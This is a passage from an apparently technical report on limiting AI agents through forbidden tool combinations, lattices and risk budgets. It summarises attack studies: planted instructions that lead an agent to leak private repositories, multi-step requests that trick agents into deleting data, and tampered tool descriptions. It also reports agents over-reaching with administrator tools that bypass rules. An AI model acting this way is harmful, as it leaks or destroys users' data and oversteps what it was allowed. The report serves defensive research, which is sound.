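The program confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. A reviewer who tested each tool separately would have missed most of the vulnerabilities. The proportion may differ outside the study, because Wu and colleagues built the program to find chains. A malicious user, rather than planted content, triggered 62% of the vulnerabilities. A list may also not be the best remedy. Wu and colleagues' first recommendation is to restrict the dangerous tool itself, for example by replacing a tool that runs any command with one that runs a fixed command on checked inputs.

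The study suggests that lists can be manageable. The applications had about 50 tools each, and 50 tools make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. But the program found an average of only 119 plausible chains per application that ended in a dangerous operation. When Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the chains by hand, 183 were entirely correct. They did not measure how many real chains the program missed, which would matter most to someone relying on such a list.

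In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built sequences of two to six tool calls in which only the last was meant to look harmful. In their main example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and finally to clear out all compressed files, which destroys the last copy. Across 483 cases and eight models, the agents carried out the final step 91.2% of the time.

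That figure overstates how much the combination deceived the agents. The attackers were the users, and they supplied an invented history in which the agent had already completed the earlier steps. In a comparison on 390 cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, but a single request for the final step, without the history, still succeeded in 72.8%. On real tools, where the attacker could not see the files in advance, the full method's success rate was 35.5%. The models are also old now. The example is still a problem for any check on single calls, because deleting compressed files is harmless unless one of them is the only copy of something.

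Some harmful combinations do not involve data flowing from one tool to another. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested "skills", packaged procedures that an agent can load. In one set of tests, a skill that found targets and a skill that acted on them did almost no harm separately but together produced a harmful result in 33.6% of trials. A rule about sources and sinks would not catch the failure in another set, where the agent treated a skill's advice as if it were formal permission and risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

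### Programs that find or block bad combinations

Some programs search for dangerous combinations before an agent starts work. Two months after the GitHub experiment, Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of one such program. It marks each tool by how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then draws a graph of the possible tool sequences and warns the user about "toxic flows", such as a path that completes the trifecta. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) recommends the technique as a primary way to examine agents, although Thoughtworks still lists it under "Assess".

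Other programs refuse the call. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write forbidden combinations as logical rules, such as one that blocks network access after an agent has read sensitive data. They tested 20 scenarios with three versions of the policy: logical rules, hand-written risk scores, and a language model that interpreted instructions. All three versions decided every scenario correctly when the policy was complete, but accuracy fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about tools exceeding their declared behaviour. In this small test, the policy's content mattered more than its form.

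Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule: forbidden flows, flows that need no approval, flows that a person must confirm, and required flows. For the calendar agent, the strictest rule would forbid any email after the agent has listed events. That prevents the leak, but it also stops the agent from telling people that their meeting has moved. A milder option hides unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email. A list of prohibitions cannot express required flows, such as a rule that the agent must notify everyone after moving a meeting.

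### What a list can express, and how it grows

A list can express any monotone policy. The designer lists each forbidden set of actions that contains no smaller forbidden set, and the guard refuses any set that contains a listed one. If a pair is listed, the designer does not need to add the triples that include it.

A list of prohibited pairs is not always enough. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three tools that are each restricted to certain zones of a company network. The first may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so the list needs a separate entry for the triple.

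In the worst case, a list in which no entry contains another has 70 entries for the office agent's eight actions and about 601 million for 32 tools. Muruaga's list for 32 tools has only seven pairs and eight sequences, which suggests that real policies are far simpler. But a new tool can still form a bad combination with any of the existing ones, and the list won't include that combination unless somebody notices it.

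Writing the list in terms of properties reduces that work, because a new tool needs only its own labels. Schneider and colleagues do this for 32 tools with 16 different security policies. Their program combines the policies of all the tools in a session by taking the strictest value of each part, and refuses the session if the result is contradictory. In its stricter mode, it rejects 95 of the 120 pairs of policies (79.2%). When most pairs are forbidden, a list of the permitted ones would be shorter. A list based on labels also depends on their accuracy as much as a lattice does.

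### The Chinese Wall

The debate between lists and lattices predates AI agents by decades. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) described a rule for financial advisers that had the force of law in Britain. Advisers see their clients' confidential plans, so they must not advise two competitors. The rule groups companies into classes of competitors and lets an adviser read the files of at most one company in each class. Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice* gives an example with two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y. A new adviser may open any of the four files. An adviser who opens Bank A's file can never open Bank B's, but may still choose one of the oil companies.

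As a list, this policy has two entries: A with B, and X with Y. It looks much harder to express with clearances. The banks' files are equally sensitive, so no level separates them. A fixed clearance that covers both banks permits the forbidden pair, and one that covers only Bank A takes away the adviser's choice. Brewer and Nash asserted that the Bell–LaPadula model could not correctly represent the policy. (Invariant Labs' rule for GitHub is a Chinese Wall that treats every repository as a competitor of every other.)

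The two entries do not stop every leak. Suppose one adviser works for Bank A and Oil Company X, and another works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, the second can read them there, even though neither has opened the files of two competitors. Brewer and Nash blocked this route by restricting writing so severely that, as Kessler observed in *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), a subject could get write access to only one object, and only early on. Kessler instead proposed letting the set of conflicts grow as information moved.

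Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, replied that the difficulty came from treating the adviser and the adviser's programs as one. Once they are separate, an ordinary lattice can represent the policy. Each label has one slot per class of competitors, and each slot contains a company or a blank. Bank A's file has the label (A, –), and Oil Company X's file has (–, X). One label is at or below another if every company it contains appears in the same slot of the other. The join of (A, –) and (–, X) is (A, X). The labels (A, –) and (B, –) have no join among these labels, so Sandhu adds a top element, which no adviser may reach. The example has 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 labels.

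An adviser's clearance starts at (–, –) and rises with each new client. Every program the adviser runs has a fixed label at or below that clearance and obeys the usual rules for reading and writing. To update Bank A's file, the adviser starts a program at (A, –), which can't read the oil company's file. A program at (A, X) can read both files but can't write to either. Copying Bank A's plans into the oil company's file would require a program with a label at or above (A, –) and at or below (–, X), and no such label exists. The adviser can therefore work for both clients without causing the indirect leak.

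Sandhu's answer works, but it has drawbacks. The system has to keep a record of what each adviser has read and raise the adviser's clearance to match, so nobody can fix that clearance in advance. Advisers have to switch between programs, and no program can use one client's information in another's file. Like the military models, this one assumes that people can be trusted but programs can't. An agent therefore has to count as a program, with a new session for each client and no unlabelled memory between sessions.

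The lattice also does not remove the need for a list. Someone still has to decide which companies compete, and the forbidden top element only records those decisions. The same construction works for any list of prohibited combinations. The permitted sets of actions, ordered by inclusion, always form a lattice once a top element is added to serve as the join whenever a union is forbidden. But this saves effort only if the conflicts have a simple structure, as they do when competitors fall into neat classes.

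### Clark and Wilson: transactions and separation of duty

Clark and Wilson had made a broader objection to military models in 1987. They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about who reads their records, and that they have their own methods for doing so. One method is the controlled transaction, in which employees may change an account only through approved programs that keep the books consistent, for example by matching every debit with a credit. Clark and Wilson therefore specified which programs could change each record, and which employees could run each program on which records, rather than relying on security levels.

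The other method is separation of duty, which divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. One employee orders goods, another records the delivery, and a third approves the payment. An employee who could do all three could pay a fictitious supplier. The three jobs may have equal rank and involve the same records, so a clearance high enough for one would allow a person to do all three. A prohibited combination expresses the rule directly by barring whoever orders the goods from approving the payment for them.

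A firm that gives all three jobs to one agent removes this protection, and could restore it by forbidding any one agent to hold a particular pair of them. Splitting the jobs between two agents may protect the firm less than splitting them between two people. Separation of duty works because two people must conspire to commit fraud when their duties are separated, but two agents running the same model could both accept the same false invoice.

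## The case for charging actions against a numerical budget

Most limits and lists settle whether an agent may do something, but not how much of it. If the office agent has permission to delete backups, it may delete one of them or all of them. A numerical budget can set an amount in between. If deleting a backup costs 5 points and the session has 12, the agent may delete two. In general, a budget B allows the actions a₁, …, aₙ with charges c(a₁), …, c(aₙ) if

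c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B

A budget can also replace some requests for approval. An employee or agent can take an occasional risk when the task seems to justify it, and whoever set the budget knows in advance how much total risk it allows. The idea began as an attempt to loosen the American rules for people handling secret documents.

### Risk tokens for secret documents

In 2004 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, studied why intelligence agencies had trouble sharing information. The Federation of American Scientists (2004) quoted its conclusion: "The present system of classification, clearances, and access protection is broken." That system classified a document by the damage its disclosure could do. JASON wanted access to depend on how likely a particular transaction was to cause a leak. In one of its examples, reported by The Washington Times (2004), a cleared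 person who views a document once on a secure screen poses less risk than the same person with a paper copy.

JASON proposed to measure such differences in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, which would encourage people to choose safer access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) add in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that JASON suggested renewing the tokens each year and requiring a manager's approval for employees whose risk had risen.

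### Fuzzy MLS: a price between yes and no

JASON did not explain how to calculate a risk. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, supplied a method, which they developed at IBM and the US Department of Defense. They observed that the Bell–LaPadula model in effect already estimates the probability of a leak, but only ever as 0 or 1. Their model, Fuzzy MLS, allows values in between:

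risk = value of the information × probability of a leak

To estimate the chance of a deliberate leak, they first calculate how tempting a document is:

T = a^(o − s) / (m − o)

Here o is the document's level, s is the reader's clearance level, a is a number greater than 1, and m is a number greater than any document level. Temptation rises with the document's sensitivity and falls with the reader's clearance. It never reaches zero, because Cheng and colleagues assume that nobody is completely trustworthy. An S-shaped curve then turns temptation into a probability:

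p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − t)))

The constant t is the temptation at which a leak is as likely as not, and k sets how steep the curve is. A similar calculation covers accidental leaks, based on how much the reader needs each category of information.

Two boundaries divide the resulting risk scale. The system grants access without charge below the soft boundary and refuses it above the hard boundary. Between them, readers can have access if they accept a charge equal to the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary. The table shows three cases with a = 10, m = 5, k = 1 and t = 5. It ignores accidental leaks, assigns a value of 10^o to a document at level o, and sets the soft boundary at 100 and the hard boundary at 800.

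| Clearance | Document | Temptation | Probability | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | level 2 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.9 | free |
| 2 | level 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 500 | allowed for a charge of 400 |
| 1 | level 3 | 50 | about 1 | 1,000 | refused |

Bell and LaPadula's rules would deny the second reader access. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a hedge fund manager who occasionally needs detailed research on one company before making a large bet. With ordinary labels, the firm must clear the manager for every company's research or for none. With a budget, the manager can use it to get only the research that matters. The firm can also adjust the limits, for example to share information more widely during a market crisis.

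Each employee has a line of credit for these charges, and the firm periodically compares the risks an employee took with the results. Cheng and colleagues also suggest a market in which employees trade units of risk. They say the lines of credit cap the organisation's total risk, but the cap covers only the risk that is charged, and access below the soft boundary is not charged, however often it occurs.

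Cheng and colleagues accept that these probabilities are guesses rather than measurements, but argue that every access policy is a guess about what people will do, and that a number at least makes the guess explicit. In their prototype, only people could spend a budget, and programs had to obey an ordinary lattice.

### Why few organisations adopted risk budgets

The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2004 that JASON had not analysed the obstacles to a risk-based system, or the political and bureaucratic interests that the existing system served. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, observe that later schemes mostly remained designs, and suggest that simpler controls, such as permissions attached to job roles, may have worked well enough for people.

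Budgets also caused practical difficulties. Someone had to put a price on every kind of access, and employees had to think about prices on top of their work. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the designers of one later scheme wondered whether people would use up their remaining budget just before it expired. That scheme also relied on fear of an audit to make people economise. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* adds that a malicious user may do damage before anyone acts to reduce the risk, and that calculating risks may be slow in a large system.

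Some of these difficulties matter less for agents, which can compare charges at every step without tiring. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter them, so a program outside the agent has to enforce the budget, and someone still has to set the charges. Designs from autumn 2026 derive the charges differently: RATION from past runs, the Irreversibility Budget from expected losses, and elastic least privilege from the authority an agent holds.

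### RATION: thresholds from past runs

Du and colleagues designed RATION for harm that builds up during a task. In one of their examples, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to do each restart, but together the restarts keep the service unavailable.

Before a task starts, a language model assigns the user's request to a category and extracts any explicit limits. These can fix a value (send only to this address), cap a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or cap a total (at most three emails). The category adds limits based on earlier runs of similar tasks. They consist of a list of permitted tools and thresholds on three quantities:

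- the number of tool calls
- the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders
- the amount of text the model processes

By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of earlier normal runs, so about one in twenty of those runs exceeded it. RATION keeps a separate running total and budget for each quantity, so a busy but harmless run cannot use its leftover text allowance to send extra emails.

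During the task, an ordinary program checks each call and blocks any that break an explicit limit or use an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same point. A threshold of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, and passes 100 after six interventions. An agent that persists will therefore eventually get past the thresholds, although the user's explicit totals stay fixed.

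Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap, a collection of simulated environments in 14 domains with attacks generated by an automated attacker. RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. Without attacks, agents completed 80.4% of their tasks with RATION and 80.7% without it. A defence that restricts the available tools let only 11.2% of attacks succeed, but agents using it completed only 29.0% of their tasks. On three other test suites, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded against RATION.

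The budgets account for only part of this. Du and colleagues tested RATION by adding its controls one at a time, using DTap's telecommunications tasks and AgentDyn, a test suite of more open-ended tasks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Controls in force | DTap (telecommunications) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 53.7 |
| User's limits on single calls | 17.2 | 22.4 |
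| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the protection came from checks on single calls, such as checking an email's address, which need no running total. On the telecommunications tasks, the thresholds stopped no additional attacks. Running totals were more useful on AgentDyn, where the user's own limits on the totals cut successful attacks by more than half. The thresholds also reduced attacks there, but agents under attack completed 57.3% of tasks, down from 63.6%.

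The thresholds also depend on having similar past tasks. In the tests, the earlier runs came from the same test suites as the new tasks. If RATION does not recognise a task, it applies its loosest limits, permitting every tool and using the highest thresholds of any category.

Attackers who knew about RATION succeeded more often. An automated search for effective attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on the telecommunications tasks. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

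### The Irreversibility Budget: charges for expected loss

RATION monitors one task at a time, so it cannot detect harm that builds up across many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. The agents normally stay well below that amount, but when a supplier's prices jump, they all decide to buy at once. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together the orders commit the company to far more than $250,000.

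Mohammadi's remedy is to charge actions to a shared account. The charge for an action is the loss likely to remain after refunds, cancellations and other ways of recovering the money. It is small for a draft order that the company can cancel and large for a signed long-term contract. Because nobody knows the loss in advance, the charge is a cautious estimate, the 95th percentile of the possible losses. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company loses 25% of an order's value on average, but the 95th-percentile loss is 52%, so the charge for a $40,000 order is $20,800.

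Each action counts against several accounts, such as those of the agent, its team's workflow and the company. Before an agent acts, a trusted program does the following:

1. It looks up the charge, c.
2. For each account, it adds c to the charges already reserved and the charges already spent. If the sum exceeds any account's budget, it refuses the action.
3. Otherwise it reserves c in all the accounts in a single step, so that two agents cannot claim the same money.
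4. When the action is complete, it records the reserved charge as spent. If the agent cancels, it releases the reservation.

Suppose the company's account stands at $235,000. The charge for the $40,000 order would bring it to $255,800, so the program refuses the order, even if the agent and its workflow have plenty of budget left. The agent can't declare a lower charge, because the program classifies each action itself from the tool and the details of the request. It gives any action it doesn't recognise the highest charge that could apply.

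A shared account lets a few agents make normal purchases on a day when the others need nothing. If the company instead divided its $250,000 equally among the agents, each would have only $5,000, which is too little to cover the $7,800 charge for a typical $15,000 order.

Mohammadi ran the simulation 300 times. With only a limit on each order and on each agent's rate of orders, the company exceeded its tolerance in every run, with an average exposure of 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget it never did. As the number of agents grew, the gap widened:

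| Agents | Exposure with local checks only |
|---|---|
| 10 | within tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 times tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 times tolerance |

With the budget, exposure stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size. The 48-fold figure assumes that a company with 1,000 agents has the same tolerance and the same $50,000 limit per agent as one with 10. A real company would probably tighten that limit, but doing so would also block ordinary orders.

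Simpler shared controls did worse. A circuit breaker that halts all agents once losses reach the tolerance works only if losses are reported immediately. When the reporting delay was as long as the buying rush, the agents had already placed their orders, and exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, local checks let the full amount through. The budget stopped the transfers at $459,000, because many small charges add up to the same total as one large one.

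The budget keeps some work from getting done. It allowed all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of the orders during it. After the rush, routine orders had to wait for the budget to refill unless someone approved an exception. Doubling the budget eased this, but exposure then exceeded the tolerance in a third of the runs.

### How wrong charges defeat a budget

The program guarantees only that the sum of the charges stays within the budget. Actual losses stay within it only if the charges are right, and the main simulation was set up so that they were. Mohammadi then introduced errors into the charges in several ways.

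When attackers disguised final transfers as refundable ones, the charges were too low, and exposure exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. Halving every charge caused overruns in 32% of runs. Charges that were too high caused no overruns but blocked useful work. At four times the correct level, the agents could place only 5% of their orders by value. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side, since managers will notice blocked orders sooner than hidden losses.

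Losses can also rise together, which is a harder problem. When a shock reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25% for every order at once, the account still showed a safe total, but actual exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges in response helped only if the system detected the shock almost immediately. In a rush of 50 time steps, a five-step delay still left overruns in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than having no detector.

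Adding percentiles can mislead even if losses are independent. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so its charge is also zero. Two such actions have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined 95th-percentile loss is $100,000, but their charges still add up to zero. Mohammadi acknowledges this defect and mentions an alternative that avoids it: expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

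Agents are likely to face shared shocks. Mohammadi examined records of AgentDojo tests in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action. A company that runs many copies of one model should expect them to make the same mistake at around the same time.

### Elastic least privilege: charges for holding authority

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents by the minute for the authority they hold, whether or not they use it. An agent starts with a small, free baseline of permissions. It can lease more, up to a maximum set that its owner has fixed, and each lease expires.

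A separate list contains combinations that an agent may not have, however much budget it has left. (Parkinson and colleagues call this list the "ceiling", although the owner's maximum set is closer to a ceiling in the sense used so far.) Their example is Meta's Rule of Two, under which no session may have all three of the rule's properties. A session keeps each property after the lease that brought it ends, because what the agent has read stays in its context.

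The price of a permission starts from a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. If an agent has leased n permissions with weights w₁ to wₙ, it pays per minute

cost rate = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ)

The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a prohibited combination. If the session already has a share φ of the properties in the nearest one, then

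s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The factor s is 1.5 for a request with one of the three properties and 3 for a request with two. It would be infinite for a request with all three, but the system refuses such a request before calculating a charge. The factors h₁ to hₙ raise the charge for repeated requests. In the worked example, each earlier request adds at most 0.25 to the factor for a new one, and this addition halves every 30 minutes.

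Heavier permissions also have shorter maximum leases: 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and just under 7 for administering. The budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. If it reaches zero, the system withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

Suppose a coding agent's baseline lets it read public bug reports. These are untrusted input, so s starts at 1.5. The user asks the agent to fix a failed build. Leasing read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Leasing write access as well raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, because writing to a public repository adds another of the three properties, which doubles s and therefore the charge for reading too. If the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six, and then gives up both, the task uses 93 units, including the surcharge for the second request. Leasing both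 permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

These rules limit how much authority an agent can hold over time. Let e be the total weight of the leased permissions at a given moment. Since s and the surcharges are never below 1, an agent always pays at least e per minute. Over a period of t minutes that starts with b units in the budget and a refill rate of r, therefore,

total of e over the period ≤ b + rt + any extra units the owner approves

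With a full budget and no extra units, the limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, equivalent to five write permissions for the whole hour. This bound holds however the agent behaves, but only if all its authority comes through the system that issues the leases and that system can withdraw permissions promptly. A tool that stores its own password is not counted, much as Zhang and Zhang's monitor misses an unreported tool.

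### What the budget does in an attack

Parkinson and colleagues also work through an attack like the one on GitHub. The user has 48 private repositories. At minute 90 the agent begins to summarise public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it.

From minute 92 the agent leases read access to another private repository every minute. The first lease uses 3.5 units a minute, but with the surcharges, eight use 49.3. At minute 96 the agent asks for permission to propose a change to a public repository. The session already contains untrusted input and sensitive data, so the system refuses. At minute 100 the budget is too small for a ninth repository, and the owner receives a request for access to 22 private repositories, which is plainly odd for a task about bug reports. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out and the agent loses all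 eight leases. At minute 125 it tries again to publish, and the system refuses because the agent has already read private code in this session.

The budget reduced the number of repositories that the agent could read, and its rising charges alerted the owner. But the agent had access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read a lot of code. Only the ban on the forbidden combination kept that code private. Without the ban, the agent could have published the code at minute 96, when most of the budget was left. Parkinson and colleagues agree that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. They would prohibit irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

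An attacker can also use up the budget on purpose, so that the agent has none left for its real work. And the attacker may learn which files are sensitive from how much of the budget each one uses.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal that Parkinson and colleagues have not tested with a real agent. They chose the numbers in the example to illustrate the rules, and a short simulation produced the timeline. One of the scheme's central ideas is to show the agent how much of its budget each option would use, and how much its unused permissions are using, so that it can choose less authority. The bound holds whether or not the agent does so, but how much useful work it can do within its budget depends on that choice.

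### Do agents choose less authority when they can see its cost?

Agents often take more authority than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) measured this with ToolPrivBench, which has 544 scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

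In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns a message that the service is briefly unavailable and that the agent should retry. Instead of retrying, a small model, Qwen3-4B, used an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules.

Of the 11 models tested, six made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors caused most of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. It made one small model much less willing to assist with harmful tasks, but that model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

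Yang and colleagues did not tell the agents how powerful each tool was. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added that information and ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Each tool's description now ended with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For a task such as changing an employee's manager, the tools that go through the personnel system cost 3 or 4, and those that bypass it cost 8 or 9. Some runs also included an instruction to use the least authority necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, as percentages of scenarios, show the general pattern:

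| What the agent received | Powerful tool too early | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Costs | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Both | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

Visible costs halved the number of early mistakes, but mostly by postponing them. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without visible costs, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With visible costs, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before switching. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry worked.

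The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the costs with response times, early use of powerful tools did not fall significantly on any model and rose on some. In a smaller test with two models, the labels still had most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random. Accurate labels may therefore not be critical, but an attacker who can change the labels could steer the agent.

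A low rate of over-privileged choices does not always mean good judgement. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported that the task had failed. This was safe, but a user would have preferred a second attempt.

Training can teach a model to prefer ordinary tools to powerful ones. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on examples of careful tool use, and then with reinforcement learning. A model earned 1 point for completing a task with ordinary tools alone. It earned 0.3 points if it used a powerful tool only after trying all the ordinary ones, and lost 1 point if it used one earlier. For Qwen3-8B, over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

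The practice tasks were new but followed the same pattern as the test, in which ordinary tools always fail once and then work. The models may therefore have learned to retry, which is useful but narrower than learning to prefer less authority. The measure also leaves out cases where the agent uses a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one, and most of the mistakes shifted to these cases when agents could see costs. The agents had no budget that could run out in either study, so the costs they saw were only advice.

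## When a budget can replace a list of bad pairs

The firm with the office agent has a list of five bad pairs and would rather set a limit or a budget. Whether either can replace the list depends on how the pairs overlap. Mathematicians working on optimisation answered this question for budgets in the 1970s, and the theorems about budgets below come from them and their successors. The arguments about ceilings, source labels and rankings, and all the calculations for the office agent, are original to this report.

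A policy here specifies which sets of actions a session may contain, and each action counts once no matter how often the agent repeats it. Budgets can also count repetitions, which is a separate advantage.

### Smallest forbidden sets and largest permitted sets

A list of bad pairs is a monotone policy, because removing an action cannot create a bad pair. Any monotone policy can be fully described by listing either its minimal forbidden sets of actions, which become permitted if any one action is removed, or its maximal permitted sets, which become forbidden if any other action is added.

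Either description is enough to determine which sets are permitted. Removing actions from a forbidden set for as long as it stays forbidden leaves a smallest forbidden set, and adding actions to a permitted set for as long as it stays permitted produces a largest permitted set. A set is therefore forbidden exactly when it contains one of the smallest forbidden sets, and permitted exactly when it fits inside one of the largest permitted sets.

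For the office agent, the smallest forbidden sets are the five bad pairs. There are eight largest permitted sets. Each includes reading public pages, which conflicts with nothing, and either editing project files or deleting backups. The rest of the set is one of these four combinations:

- read payroll records and send to the accountant
- read health records and send to the doctor
- read payroll records and read health records
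- send to the accountant, the doctor and the public website

A list of bad pairs can be shorter or longer than a list of the largest permitted sets. If twenty actions form ten separate bad pairs, the first list has ten entries and the second has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because each largest permitted set contains one action from every pair. If the twenty actions instead form two groups of ten that must never mix, there are 100 bad pairs, and the only largest permitted sets are the two groups.

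In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that the same structure holds when an agent's capabilities can produce new ones. For example, an agent that has both an encrypted file and its key can read the contents. A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of such steps leads to a forbidden capability. Every subset of a safe set is safe, but two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one, as the file and the key do if reading the contents is forbidden. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once, but this figure does not measure how many of those steps are dangerous.

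### Why one ceiling cannot forbid a pair

Suppose each action x has a label λ(x), and a session may contain any set of actions whose labels have a join at or below the ceiling c. If the ceiling permits x and y separately, then λ(x) ≤ c and λ(y) ≤ c, so c is an upper bound of both labels. The join is their least upper bound, so

λ(x) ∨ λ(y) ≤ c

and the ceiling permits the pair. The same argument works for any number of actions. A single ceiling therefore has exactly one largest permitted set, which contains every action it permits at all. A more elaborate lattice does not help. The designer could give a bad pair a higher label than the join of its parts, but would first have to notice that the pair was bad, which is the work of writing a list.

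With the fixed ceiling that Zhang and Zhang propose, the user can know the bound when granting the permission, without analysing what the agent might do. But the bound can include both halves of a bad pair.

### Two repairs

The first repair is to set several alternative ceilings and require the whole session to stay under at least one. If the firm uses its eight largest permitted sets as ceilings, it reproduces its list exactly, and the same method works for any monotone policy. The guard tracks which ceilings still fit, starting with all eight. After the agent reads payroll records, four remain. After it also sends something to the accountant, two remain, and neither allows health records, the doctor or the website. The agent's earlier choices limit its later ones, as an adviser's do under the Chinese Wall.

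This works only if one ceiling has to cover the entire session. ConLeash also stores several approved boundaries, but it checks each call separately, so one approval might cover reading the payroll and another posting to the website. That is why it also needs its taint mark and standing orders.

The second repair is to compare sources with sinks. Each source has a label for what it contains, and each sink has a clearance for what it may receive. A source and a sink may occur together if the label is at or below the clearance. The office needs two categories:

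| Source | Label | Sink | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read payroll records | {payroll} | Send to the accountant | {payroll} |
| Read health records | {health} | Send to the doctor | {health} |
| Read public pages | { } | Send to a public website | { } |

Payroll may go to the accountant because {payroll} is a subset of {payroll}, but not to the doctor because {payroll} is not a subset of {health}. The website may receive only public pages. These labels reproduce four of the five bad pairs. If a session has several sources and sinks, the guard checks that the join of the sources' labels is at or below the meet of the sinks' clearances, as in Denning's model.

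The fifth pair, editing project files and deleting backups, involves no flow of information. The firm could still make it fit the scheme by treating editing as a source with a third category, "edited", and including that category in every clearance except the one for deleting backups. But "edited" would describe nothing about the data and would just be the fifth entry on the list in another form.

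Each category forbids every pairing of a source that carries it with a sink that lacks it. A single category, "secret", can therefore keep ten secret files away from ten public outlets, which would take 100 entries on a list. The office needs more than one category, because one that kept payroll from the doctor and health data from the accountant would also keep payroll from the accountant, which the firm wants to allow.

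### Why one ranking or one budget fails

The firm might prefer a single scale to a set of categories. Suppose it gives each source and sink a rank r and lets information go only to sinks that rank at least as high as the source. Allowing payroll to go to the accountant but not the doctor, and health records to the doctor but not the accountant, requires

r(accountant) ≥ r(payroll) > r(doctor) ≥ r(health) > r(accountant)

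The accountant would have to rank above the accountant, which is impossible.

A single budget fails too. Let c be the charge for each action and B the budget. The two permitted pairs must fit within it, and the two forbidden pairs must exceed it:

- c(payroll) + c(accountant) ≤ B
- c(health) + c(doctor) ≤ B
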